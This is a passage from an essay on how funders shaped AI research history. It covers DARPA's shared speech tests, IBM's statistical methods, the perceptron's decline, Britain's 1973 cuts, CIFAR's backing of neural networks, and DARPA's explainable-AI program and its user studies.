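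The most favorable accounts of this story come from people who were on the winning side. Liberman's organization, the Linguistic Data Consortium, distributes many of the datasets, and he and Wayne wrote a history of the program. Interactive AI Magazine's summary of that history attributes the breakthroughs to DARPA's ambitious numerical targets, strong multiyear funding and shared tests. But it adds that researchers also had growing amounts of data and rapidly increasing computing power, which DARPA can take only some of the credit for.

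The order of events is also less clear for written language than for speech. Many researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remember tests becoming prominent only in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when statistical methods were already spreading. Some thought the tests arrived with methods from machine learning and statistics. Others thought a growing field needed them because researchers could no longer keep track of progress through people they knew. If so, the tests may have been partly a result of the change DARPA gets credit for.

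### IBM's head start

IBM's Continuous Speech Recognition group is the best evidence of what would have happened without Wayne. IBM launched the group in 1971, and Frederick Jelinek soon became its manager. With the slogan "There's no data like more data," the group began in 1972 to turn speech recognition from a problem about language and perception into a purely statistical one, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science.

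The group relied on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden steps, each roughly corresponding to part of a sound. Each step has a certain probability of producing each kind of noise and of leading to each possible next step. A computer estimates these probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to explain how people produce or understand speech. The computer then looks for the chain of steps most likely to have produced a new recording.

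IBM had a commercial reason to like the statistical approach. Li argues that the company wanted to create demand for more powerful computers, and the statistical programs needed them. When the Bakers worked at IBM in the late 1970s, their program could recognize 1,000 words, but a large computer took about an hour to decode one sentence.

DARPA therefore didn't invent the statistical approach or keep it alive. Even without Wayne, though, government money would still have been part of its history. Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces the hidden Markov model to government-sponsored work on cryptography in the 1960s, and the Bakers first applied it to speech at a university with a large DARPA contract.

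In speech recognition, statistical methods would probably have won anyway. IBM and AT&T both had the method and the money, and computers were getting cheaper. DARPA may still have affected the timing. The Bakers left IBM in 1979, frustrated by its reluctance to turn the research into simple products, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Dragon received the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. In July 1997 it released a program that could take dictation from someone speaking normally, and IBM rushed out a competitor the next month. Without Dragon, IBM might have waited longer. But the Bakers started building that program only after they realized, in late 1993, that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for it, so DARPA's money can't have brought it forward by much.

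The case for displacement is stronger in written language, where rules were better established and statistics had fewer supporters. In the late 1980s, IBM began applying its statistical methods to French-to-English translation, although nobody on the team spoke French. Green explains that this was much more controversial than its speech work. Linguists could dismiss speech recognition as an engineering problem about sound, but translation seemed to require an understanding of meaning. DARPA's joint workshops on speech and language, from 1989 to 1994, brought researchers who had already accepted statistics into regular contact with those who hadn't.

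Without the workshops and tests, IBM's translation program might have remained an oddity for a while, especially since many of its researchers later left the company, some of them for hedge funds. But the web made digital text plentiful in the 1990s, which would have made statistical methods attractive anyway. DARPA probably brought the change forward by several years, though nobody can say how many. By the standard used for other cases, DARPA produced progress and perhaps helped statistical methods win earlier, but it probably didn't change which approach won.

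Even this estimate may give the tests too much credit. The government funded speech and language research almost continuously for three decades, while most government programs last about five years. Wayne was also good at finding agencies that needed the results, such as those that wanted to read foreign material in English. Japan's Fifth Generation project lacked such customers. A funder who copied the tests without the long-term funding or the customers might get a much smaller effect.

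### Choosing a winner or building a contest

DARPA seems to have set up a contest without deciding in advance which method should win. Wayne wanted results that nobody could fake, and his tests left contractors free to choose their methods. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that such challenges have repeatedly taken computers from poor to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints, voices and text, using several different technologies. It suggests that other approaches might have done as well as deep learning given the same resources and rewards.

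The tests' later history also suggests that they don't protect any particular method. Church and Liberman think shared tests have been good for deep learning, and report that some colleagues think the field was slow to accept neural networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how several other statistical methods faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Measurement therefore later hurt some of the approaches it had helped in the 1990s and 2000s.

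Whoever designs a shared test still decides what counts as success. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that the US government's tests narrowed AI research to one goal, accurate predictions on practical tasks. Earlier researchers had also valued explanations, simplicity, efficiency and consistent theory, but they disagreed about how to weigh these aims, and the field had split into camps. Koch and Peterson think the narrower goal produced AI's most dramatic progress and also prepared the way for a field devoted to ever-larger neural networks. They attribute much of the later focus on such networks to technology companies, because those companies paid for the computing and data.

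Shared tests make their designers more powerful than most grant-makers. A grant for statistical methods in 1986 would have influenced only the people who received it, whereas the tests kept drawing both funded and unfunded researchers toward the methods that predicted best, including some that DARPA had never considered. But designers can choose only which quality a test rewards, and they have to accept whichever approach does best on it.

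### What the scores left out

The word error rate counts a missing "the" as heavily as a wrong city, although only the wrong city would send a traveler to the wrong place. DARPA's 1970s program had tried to measure errors of meaning, which matter more to users, but the word error rate was simpler and harder to dispute.

Scores can also be a poor guide to how well a system will work in practice. Jack Godfrey, who led the collection of Switchboard, observed a large gap between results on standard academic tests and results on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about. Church and Hestness give a related example from programs that label parts of speech. These programs agree with human judges about as often as the judges agree with each other, so they appear to be as good as people. But the score counts every disagreement the same way, even though two judges who disagree may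 both have reasonable answers, while a program sometimes makes mistakes that no person would make.

Church now worries about the movement he helped start. He says he and his colleagues wanted only a seat at the table, but succeeded so well that "there is no longer much room for anything else". He complains that publication now depends on little but numbers, and that researchers no longer think they need to explain how their systems work. Koch and Peterson similarly argue that if researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the current record, their safest choice is to make small improvements to a method that already works.

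DARPA's tests gave programs no credit for being legible. If one group's rules had a 12% error rate and another group's unreadable statistics had a 10% error rate, the second group won, even if a user could have found and fixed every mistake in the first group's program. A funder could try scoring legibility too, but that is harder than scoring speech recognition, because people mostly agree on which words someone said and agree much less on what makes a good explanation. DARPA's own explainable AI program, three decades after Wayne's first tests, had no shared test for explanations.

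## Neural networks when few funders wanted them

American funders had mostly given up on neural networks by 1970. The approach came back into fashion in the late 1980s, fell out of fashion again, and then, in the form of deep learning, overtook other statistical methods in speech and language research in the 2010s. This history helps show whether funders can end a paradigm by refusing to pay for it, and whether a little money can sustain one.

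### What *Perceptrons* proved

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced that it was funding the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt was developing at Cornell. In a demonstration, a computer simulating the perceptron classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and got 97 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, explains that the perceptron judged pictures by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if they appeared in random places.

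Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who favored symbolic AI, began a detailed study of what perceptrons couldn't do in the early 1960s and published it as *Perceptrons* in 1969. The best-known limit concerns "exclusive or", the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. The simplest perceptron adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the right answers require four things at once:

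```
neither input on:    0 is not above t
only the first on:   a is above t
only the second on:  b is above t
both on:             a + b is not above t
```

The top line means t is zero or more. If a and b are each above t, their sum is above 2t, and therefore above t, which contradicts the bottom line. So no choice of weights will work.

A network with an extra layer can solve the problem easily. One unit in the middle detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when only the "at least one" unit is active. But researchers in the 1960s had no good way to train the middle units. Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 method could train them. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. They offered only an intuitive judgment that extending the work to networks with more layers would be "sterile".

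### The money had gone before the book

Minsky later told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, but that "our book put a stop to those". Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky had produced the book partly because they saw money and effort being wasted on misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use.

The interviews and records in Olazaran's thesis suggest that most of the damage came earlier. By 1969 two of the three main American groups had left the field. Bernard Widrow's group was applying its learning method to antennas and telephone systems. The Stanford Research Institute group ran out of money for its network in 1966 and moved to robotics. Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, and DARPA hundreds of thousands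 or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out.

Neural networks struggled to attract funding for several reasons. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt wasn't promising a large practical payoff, and from about 1965 US agencies increasingly wanted one. An amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget then required military research to have direct military relevance, and a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt's remaining grants "melted like summer snow". Meanwhile, DARPA was paying for about 75% of American AI research, mostly symbolic work at a few universities. Those universities also had the best computers, while the Stanford Research Institute's neural network group had to wait until 1964 for a computer to run simulations on.

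Olazaran concludes that *Perceptrons* was the final push in a decline that was already well under way, and the dates support him. He also argues that the mathematics didn't require people to read the book as a case against all neural networks, and that they did so because symbolic AI had become powerful. He is right about the mathematics, but he follows a school of sociology that treats technical superiority as a result of winning a dispute, and therefore not as an explanation of who won. Starting from that view, he was unlikely to conclude that neural networks lost because they didn't work well enough, though some of his own sources thought so. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt from the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped, because 1960s hardware was inadequate and a large machine would have been pointless.

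Research on neural networks continued even when funders refused to support it. Through the 1970s, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and a few others kept working on them. Much of this research moved into neuroscience and psychology, where researchers could ask for money to study the brain without persuading anyone that they were building intelligent machines.

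### Britain's cuts of 1973

The British government withdrew money from a much larger part of AI. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill to review the field, partly because of quarrels within Edinburgh's large AI department. His main technical objection was that programs that did well on small problems would fail on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to consider grows explosively with the size of the problem. With ten choices at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible versions and a ten-step plan has 10 billion.

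Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which was mainly building robots. He expected automation to become ordinary engineering, brain models to join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers to abandon the bridge. The government then ended support for AI in most British universities, which hurt robotics most. Lighthill judged neural networks fairly favorably because he thought brain models had had some success. Olazaran notes that Lighthill gave them as much attention as symbolic AI, which would have been unlikely in the United States.

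Geoffrey Hinton's career shows one way research can outlast a national funding cut, because he took his British training to American universities that still had money for AI. He began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, and his adviser told him every week that he was wasting his time, according to *Mr. Robot* (Onstad, 2018). After finishing, he worked at Sussex and San Diego, then spent five years on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon (CIFAR biography). One career can't show where other researchers went, and Hinton might have left Britain anyway.

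Britain resumed public funding of AI ten years after the cuts, through the Alvey Programme. It did so in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, while the problem of combinatorial explosion remained unsolved. Expert systems, the main commercial success of those years, fit Lighthill's observation that AI programs worked only in narrow areas where their builders had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge. Symbolic AI had continued to develop after Britain's cuts because DARPA kept funding it. Neural networks had no comparable backer after the 1960s and recovered more slowly.

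### DARPA joins a boom

Neural network research was already recovering when DARPA took an interest again. In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organized a small meeting in California for people who were working on similar ideas but didn't know each other well. More followed, and by 1986 the group had published Rumelhart and colleagues' training method and a widely read pair of books.

A program called NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text from examples, attracted particular attention. It reached 95% accuracy on the text it had trained on and 78% on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial rule-based program, did better, but it had taken about 15 years of research, while NETtalk had taken a summer. DECtalk's designer replied that the part NETtalk imitated had taken only three years. According to a count that Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers rose from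 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks in the summer of 1987, shortly after a conference on the subject in San Diego had drawn 1,500 people. Widrow directed the study from October 1987 to February 1988, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) is its final report. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, although Widrow had reportedly wanted five times as much. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, called neural networks more important than the atom bomb.

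Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, was more careful. He called the program a gamble on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems even though small networks did poorly on small ones, and he admitted that the theory wasn't good enough to support this. His description fairly describes the bet that succeeded in 2012, when networks and computers were much larger.

DARPA approved $33 million, about a twelfth of the amount proposed. Olazaran says the program was to last 28 months, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) says 17, and The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* calls it a two-year "seed grant". DARPA wanted to find out whether a larger investment would be worthwhile, partly by comparing neural networks with established methods on tasks such as recognizing speech and military targets.

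The clearest result was that neural network research became respectable. By 1989 NASA, the National Science Foundation and most other large American research agencies had neural network programs, as did several European governments. Alspector and Dietterich's *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* lists neural networks as one of four lines of machine learning research that DARPA supported and guided. But DARPA's influence on the other agencies is hard to separate from the effect of the boom itself. An article from the period, reprinted in Popular Science's *From the archives*, reports that more than 100 companies, including IBM and AT&T, were already working on neural networks.

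DARPA funded neural networks when they were popular, but its program did not secure the field's future either. By 2004 most computer scientists were pursuing other techniques, and neural networks were at the bottom of another slump.

### CIFAR's half a million dollars a year

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that gets much of its money from governments, supported neural networks during that slump. It connects researchers at different universities who are interested in the same question. Hinton had been a fellow since 1987, when he moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto. He said he came "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship" (Do 2025, in *Reach 2025*). He also opposed American policy in Central America and disliked the Defense Department's role in paying for AI research, so DARPA's dominance of the field may have helped drive him away.

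In 2004 Hinton and several colleagues proposed a CIFAR program, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which he directed until 2013. Its members included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York University. Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which programs to approve, was a physician and could not judge the technical argument. He was impressed that the other scientists went quiet whenever Hinton spoke, and he liked the group's ambition.

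Estimates of the budget differ widely. *'Future leaders'* (Hemmadi, 2024) gives the most specific figure, reporting that CIFAR provided $2.5 million over five years, or $500,000 a year. Another figure in circulation is about $10 million over ten years. Both could be right if CIFAR spent much more in the second five years, when neural networks were beginning to work, so $500,000 a year is probably the better estimate of its initial funding. That is less than 4% of DARPA's planned annual spending, even if DARPA's program lasted the full 28 months.

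About 15 researchers came to the meeting where the group made its case. Split equally, $500,000 would give each of them about $33,000, which is a ninth of the $300,000 medical grant in Myers's calculations and too little to run a laboratory. The researchers had salaries and students at their universities, as well as other grants, and CIFAR paid for them to meet.

From 2005 the program also ran a summer school. The first one brought 28 people to Toronto, where professors taught in the mornings and students spent some afternoons testing models together. Bawagan (2018), in *CIFAR Summer School brings together the next generation of AI researchers*, explains that few universities taught deep learning at the time and that AI conferences had little room for it. The school partly made up for this. One student, Graham Taylor, saw someone from Bengio's group present a solution to a problem he had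 been working on for months. When Taylor later needed a government grant, Hugo Larochelle, whom he knew from the school, lent him a successful application to study. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, attended several times.

Hinton called the program "crucial" in *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’* (Farrow, 2019), an article that CIFAR published. He said that its idea of putting the best people in contact with one another worked really well. Hinton directed the program and was its main beneficiary, so he is hardly neutral, but he was also in the best position to know whether the meetings changed his work.

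Even so, much of what CIFAR gets credit for existed before 2004. Sutskever remembers about ten students in Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, and Bengio and LeCun had their own groups. Hinton's explanation of his influence doesn't depend on CIFAR either. He says in Onstad's profile that he was one of very few professors who believed in neural networks, so the students who agreed with him came to Toronto and he could choose the best.

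CIFAR's 1987 fellowship may have mattered more than its 2004 program. Hinton credits money for full-time research with giving him a foothold in the field, according to the Vector Institute's *AI community celebrates Dr. Geoffrey Hinton at Evolution of Deep Learning Symposium*. Canada's science and engineering research council also paid for his work after the move, according to Sandusky (2024), writing for CIFAR in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. Without the fellowship, he would probably have continued somewhere else, with less time and perhaps fewer students.

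### What else the 2012 breakthrough needed

According to The Logic, in December 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, presented a neural network that classified photographs much better than other kinds of AI. The basic recipe of many layers, plenty of data and Rumelhart and colleagues' training method had been available since 1986. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, an unsigned online history, lists the missing pieces as graphics processors, the ImageNet dataset and two improvements to the networks.

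CIFAR had little to do with the hardware or the data. Graphics processors came from the video game industry, and Fei-Fei Li's group in the United States built ImageNet, an enormous collection of labeled photographs. ImageNet also gave researchers a shared test, much like DARPA's in speech recognition, so those who distrusted neural networks could see that the new network had won. CIFAR gave its name to CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset of 60,000 images that many researchers used for experiments.

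CIFAR has a better claim to credit for the improvements to the networks. Older units used the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), whose output hardly changes when the sum s is far from 0. Training sends a correction backward through the network and, at each layer, multiplies it by the slope of this formula, which is never more than 0.25. After five layers, the slopes alone have made the correction at least 1,024 times smaller (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4), so the early layers barely learn. The newer unit outputs s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for any positive sum, so the correction doesn't shrink in this way. The other improvement, dropout, switches off units at random during training, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Hinton's group introduced dropout, and CIFAR members did much of the work that established the newer unit.

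Companies and other agencies were also paying for neural networks by then. LeCun and colleagues had used them to read handwritten postal codes in 1989. By 2010 Google was using LeCun's method to blur faces and license plates in Street View, and DARPA was using it to detect distant obstacles, according to CIFAR's *It’s only impossible until it’s not*. Google's network that learned to recognize cats was released a few months before Hinton's result. Neural networks therefore probably would not have remained a curiosity for long once fast hardware and large datasets existed.

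CIFAR's money probably made the breakthrough come sooner. When the hardware arrived, a group of people already knew how to train deep networks, and they knew one another. If they had all given up in 2004, someone would have had to relearn the craft from old papers, which might have taken several years. The evidence that CIFAR changed which paradigm won is much weaker. Hinton brought the idea of neural networks to CIFAR, which decided that he was worth backing rather than picking the idea from a list of possible futures for AI.

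### The small bets nobody remembers

CIFAR's later accounts exaggerate its foresight. Its anniversary timeline lists Hinton among the first researchers in its 1983 AI program, but he joined in 1987 according to its news pages. The timeline also lists the program's main achievements over the following decade as computer vision and knowledge representation, the latter a central topic of symbolic AI. In the 1980s, then, CIFAR was backing good AI researchers of several kinds.

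The larger problem is that people study this grant because it succeeded. Suppose 20 funders each support a different unpopular approach, and each approach has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), even if none of the funders has special insight. Historians will ask what the winner's funder did right, even though the failed programs may have had equally loyal members and equally good summer schools.

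Such bets can still be sensible. Funding all 20 at CIFAR's initial price would cost $50 million over five years, which is little to pay for a good chance of something as important as deep learning. But this works best for a funder who would be happy for any of the 20 to succeed. A funder who wants one particular approach to win, because it is safer or easier to understand, has only a 5% chance of seeing that happen.

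## DARPA's explainable AI program

In August 2016 DARPA asked researchers to propose machine learning systems that could explain their decisions to the people using them. The resulting program, Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), ran from 2017 to 2021 and was the first large program meant to make such systems understandable. CIFAR had backed a group of researchers and their existing idea, whereas DARPA first decided that it wanted explainable systems and then looked for people who could build them.

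David Gunning, the DARPA manager who created the program, had met US intelligence analysts whose software picked out items worth investigating from huge amounts of video and other data, without giving reasons they could check. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that one analyst told him she would be blamed for the software's mistakes because her name went on every recommendation she passed on.

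DARPA also hoped for a new kind of AI. Gunning, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, divided the field's history into waves. The first relied on hand-written knowledge and the second on statistical learning. In the coming "third wave", systems would build models that explain what they observe. DARPA (2020) presented XAI as a step toward that third wave, so the program can be judged on whether it changed which paradigm won, as well as on whether it produced good research.

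### The trade-off behind the program

DARPA started from the premise that the most accurate methods are also the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* with a chart that has deep learning at one end, as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees at the other. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60 and then whether the patient smokes, and each path ends in a prediction. A path through ten questions is easy to follow. A tree that recognized dogs from raw pixels would need too many questions for anyone to read, and it would probably still be less accurate than a neural network.

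DARPA's chart was "notional", so the positions on it were not measurements. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reprinted it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) and called it fictional. She argued that when data come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offenses, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. Her best-known example is a short set of rules that predicts who will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use.

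Gunning and Aha cite a readable model for predicting strokes, which Rudin helped to build, as an early example of what they wanted. Her evidence is strongest for tables of data, while DARPA's teams worked mostly on images, video and simulated vehicles. She has also helped design image-recognition networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, and reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. The trade-off may therefore be smaller than DARPA assumed even for images, though nobody has shown that it disappears for the largest general-purpose systems.

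### Three routes to an explanation

DARPA backed more than one method. It sorted the proposals into three groups: models that people can understand because of how they are built, deep networks that also produce explanations, and simpler models that imitate an opaque one.

A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas built readable models that combine logical statements with probabilities. It restricted their form so that a computer could answer questions about them quickly, and tested them on cooking videos. If a video showed a knife, a carrot and a moving hand, a model might conclude with probability 0.9 that the person was cutting the carrot. The user could see which observations led to that conclusion and correct a faulty link. These models were the closest the program came to the grandparent rule or MYCIN. But the team also combined them with neural networks to make them more accurate,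 so some of the reasoning could still be opaque.

Raytheon BBN, a research company that had taken part in DARPA's speech program in the 1970s, worked on deep networks that could explain their decisions. Its team matched individual units in a network to things people have words for, such as wheels and handlebars. When those units were active, the program could label an object a bicycle and list its two wheels and handlebars as the reason. The University of California, Berkeley trained one network to make decisions and a second to write the explanations. But the second network is as hard to inspect as the first, and it may learn to write convincing explanations that don't reflect what the first network did.

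DARPA called the imitation of opaque models "model induction". The best-known example predates the program's contracts. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin of the University of Washington published a method that hides patches of a picture, records how the network's score changes, and fits a simple sum to the results. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "wolf". The score falls to 0.2 when the method hides the snow in the background, but only to 0.85 when it hides the animal's head. The sum would be:

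```
score for "wolf" ≈ 0.15 + 0.70 × (snow visible) + 0.05 × (head visible)
```

In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, Gunning used the example of a network that mostly detects snow, since a user who knows about the snow can guess when the system will fail. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained the network to be faulty, to see whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students who knew some machine learning, 10 trusted it after seeing its predictions, and only 3 still did after seeing the explanations.

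Within the program, Texas A&M explained a deep network that detects fake news by training simple models, which a person could read, to copy its answers. The company Charles River Analytics went further by running experiments on an opaque system. It added or removed a concept that people understand, watched what the system did, and built a model of cause and effect from the results.

DARPA had left room for alternatives to deep learning, but most of the 11 teams chose to modify or explain deep networks, in line with where the field was already heading. Gunning told TechTalks in January 2019 that deep learning was only starting to become prominent when the program began, but was now "sort of the only game in town".

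### Money, teams and tests

Gunning (2016) told bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. Charles River Analytics reported a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year, the top of that range.

The program's total cost has to come from DARPA's yearly budget documents. The amount for 2017 is in DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), and DARPA (2019) gives the rest:

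| Fiscal year | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.1 million | Actual |
| 2018 | $17.4 million | Actual |
| 2019 | $18.8 million | Estimate |
| 2020 | $26.1 million | Request |

These add up to about $73 million. The table leaves out fiscal year 2021, when the program was still running. But the request for 2020 may be too high, because DARPA requested $22 million for 2019 and later estimated less than $19 million. The total was probably between $70 million and $90 million. Even $90 million is less than a quarter of what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project, before adjusting for inflation.

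Of the 11 development teams, three worked on both data analysis and autonomous vehicles, three only on vehicles and five only on data analysis. One test involved a simulated aircraft looking for lost hikers in a national park. DARPA also paid psychologists at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition to study what makes an explanation good. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

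The evaluators wanted to know whether explanations helped people, which is a stricter test than whether people liked them. Their plan compared users who received full, partial or no explanations with users of a standard system that could not produce them. Without the standard system as a baseline, a team could make its system perform worse in order to make it explainable, then take credit when explanations recovered some of the lost performance. The researchers measured users' satisfaction, their performance on the task, and how well they could predict the system's next action. They also checked whether users trusted the system when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong.

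### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Some 10,800 of them did the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the first year, most participants were online workers of this kind or college students. They could show whether an explanation was understandable, but they faced far less pressure than an analyst who is accountable for a report.

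An experiment by the Oregon State team shows how hard it was to get a clear benefit from explanations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people watched an AI system play a simple strategy game and were scored on how well they understood its play. Some saw a map of the system's attention, some saw bars showing the rewards it predicted for each move, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only people who saw both did significantly better than those who saw neither. Each group had about 31 people, so either explanation alone may have had a small effect that the study could not detect. But a company could not conclude from this result that adding attention maps alone would help its users understand a system.

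SRI, another contractor, tested explanations in a guessing game. The AI system picked an image, and a person asked it questions to work out which one. People guessed correctly more often overall when the system explained its answers, but when the explanations were wrong or unhelpful, people did worse than those who had received none. Researchers at Georgia Tech, one of BBN's partners, found that existing explanations did not help people predict how a question-answering system would respond or when it would fail, but letting people practice with the system did.

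The Rutgers team had more success by choosing examples for people to study. Participants initially expected the AI system to classify pictures as they would. The examples corrected this expectation and made participants better at predicting the system's judgments. Predicting a system's judgments may be a more realistic goal than fully understanding it, because users can tell when to check a system if they know where it differs from a person.

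Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), a study by Bansal and colleagues outside the program, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. That would be worse than no explanation for the analyst who spoke to Gunning, because she would sign off on more of the software's mistakes, and with more confidence.

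### The plans DARPA abandoned

DARPA originally intended to compare the teams on common problems, as it had done successfully in speech recognition. In his 2016 briefing, Gunning asked bidders to avoid problems tailored to a single project and to consider ones that could grow into an open international competition. In early 2019 he still expected four or five common problems. The evaluators dropped them, and each team continued to choose its own.

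Gunning and colleagues write that it "quickly became clear" that covering a variety of problems would be more valuable, but DARPA was still planning tests on problems chosen by the government in its March 2019 budget document, almost two years into the program. Their reasoning is understandable. An explanation that helps someone find hikers may have little in common with one that helps someone judge a news story, and a single test would have favored whichever teams happened to suit it. Instead, the Naval Research Laboratory scored the quality of each team's experiment, including its choice of participants and its analysis. These scores showed whether a study was well designed, but not which team had the best explanations.

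The psychologists also fell short of DARPA's goal, which was to turn theories of explanation into a computer model that could predict how good an explanation would be. Gunning and colleagues admit that this was "a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model of how an explanation should change a user's understanding, then performance, and eventually trust.

The loss of the computer model probably mattered more than it seems. Speech researchers could count their errors by computer, but XAI researchers who changed an explanation had to recruit people to test whether it was better. With a working model of explanation, teams could have improved their systems as quickly as speech researchers did, and a common test would have been much cheaper to run. But a team could also have learned to score well on the model without helping anyone.

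### The managers' own verdict

The most complete account of the program is a retrospective by people who ran it. Gunning managed the program until 2019, when his co-author Matt Turek took over. Eric Vorm led the evaluation, and Yunyan Wang supported DARPA as a contractor. They submitted the article to a journal on November 9, 2021, and the reviews were complete six days later. The article is honest in several respects, but it is not an independent evaluation.

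"DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective" concluded that XAI had no universal solution, because different people need different explanations. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient. The paper also said that measuring explanations needed much more work, and that the best studies came from teams that included psychologists as well as computer scientists.

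Their most interesting finding contradicts the premise of the program. They found evidence that making a system explain itself can sometimes improve its performance. Normally, training corrects a network only for wrong answers. A network that must also explain itself gets a second correction:

```
training error = error in the answer + weight × error in the explanation
```

Suppose a network learns to name birds from photographs, and one species always appears on the same kind of branch. The network could name that species correctly every time in training just by looking at the branch. But if people have marked the beak and feathers as the reasons, its explanation will be wrong until it learns to use those features, and then it should also recognize the bird in flight. The managers cautioned that this may not hold in every case. Someone also has to supply the reasons, and a network given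 the same number of extra labeled photographs might have improved just as much.

They also highlighted a Berkeley result in which users trusted a system more if it could take their advice as well as explain itself. The added trust is good only if the advice made the system more reliable, since the program's aim was for users to trust systems the right amount.

### Explanations that mislead

Rudin's main objection applies to any explanation that comes from outside the model. If a simple copy reproduced an opaque model perfectly, the opaque one would be unnecessary, so the copy must be wrong somewhere. Suppose a decision tree imitates a fake-news detector and matches its output on 900 of 1,000 stories. For the other 100, the tree explains a decision that the detector didn't make. Even where their outputs match, the two may rely on different features of the story. Rudin concludes that for decisions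 about bail or medical treatment, people should use a readable model instead of trying to explain an opaque one.

Heat maps have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. They were outlining the objects in the picture, which looks like an explanation to anyone who expects the network to rely on those objects. Other methods passed the test, so the result supports checking explanations more than abandoning them.

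Defenders of after-the-fact explanation reply that many opaque systems are already in use and that, for some tasks, no readable model works as well. Gunning conceded to AFCEA that a model of what generally happens inside the black box may not match the system's exact algorithm. A rough model can still reveal that a wolf detector is relying on snow. But it is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, because the dangerous behavior may occur in the cases the rough model gets wrong.

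Readable models can mislead people too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. People predicted the model's output better when it was simple and they could see its workings. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Following Rudin's advice removes the gap between the explanation and the model, but people still have to use the explanation well.

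### From network dissection to later research

BBN's bicycle example depends on knowing which unit detects wheels. A method called network dissection, from a group at MIT that included David Bau and Bolei Zhou, finds out automatically. It takes a large set of pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colors, and records where in each picture a given unit is most active. It then compares those areas with the outlines:

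```
match = area where the unit is active and the concept appears
        / area where at least one of these is true
```

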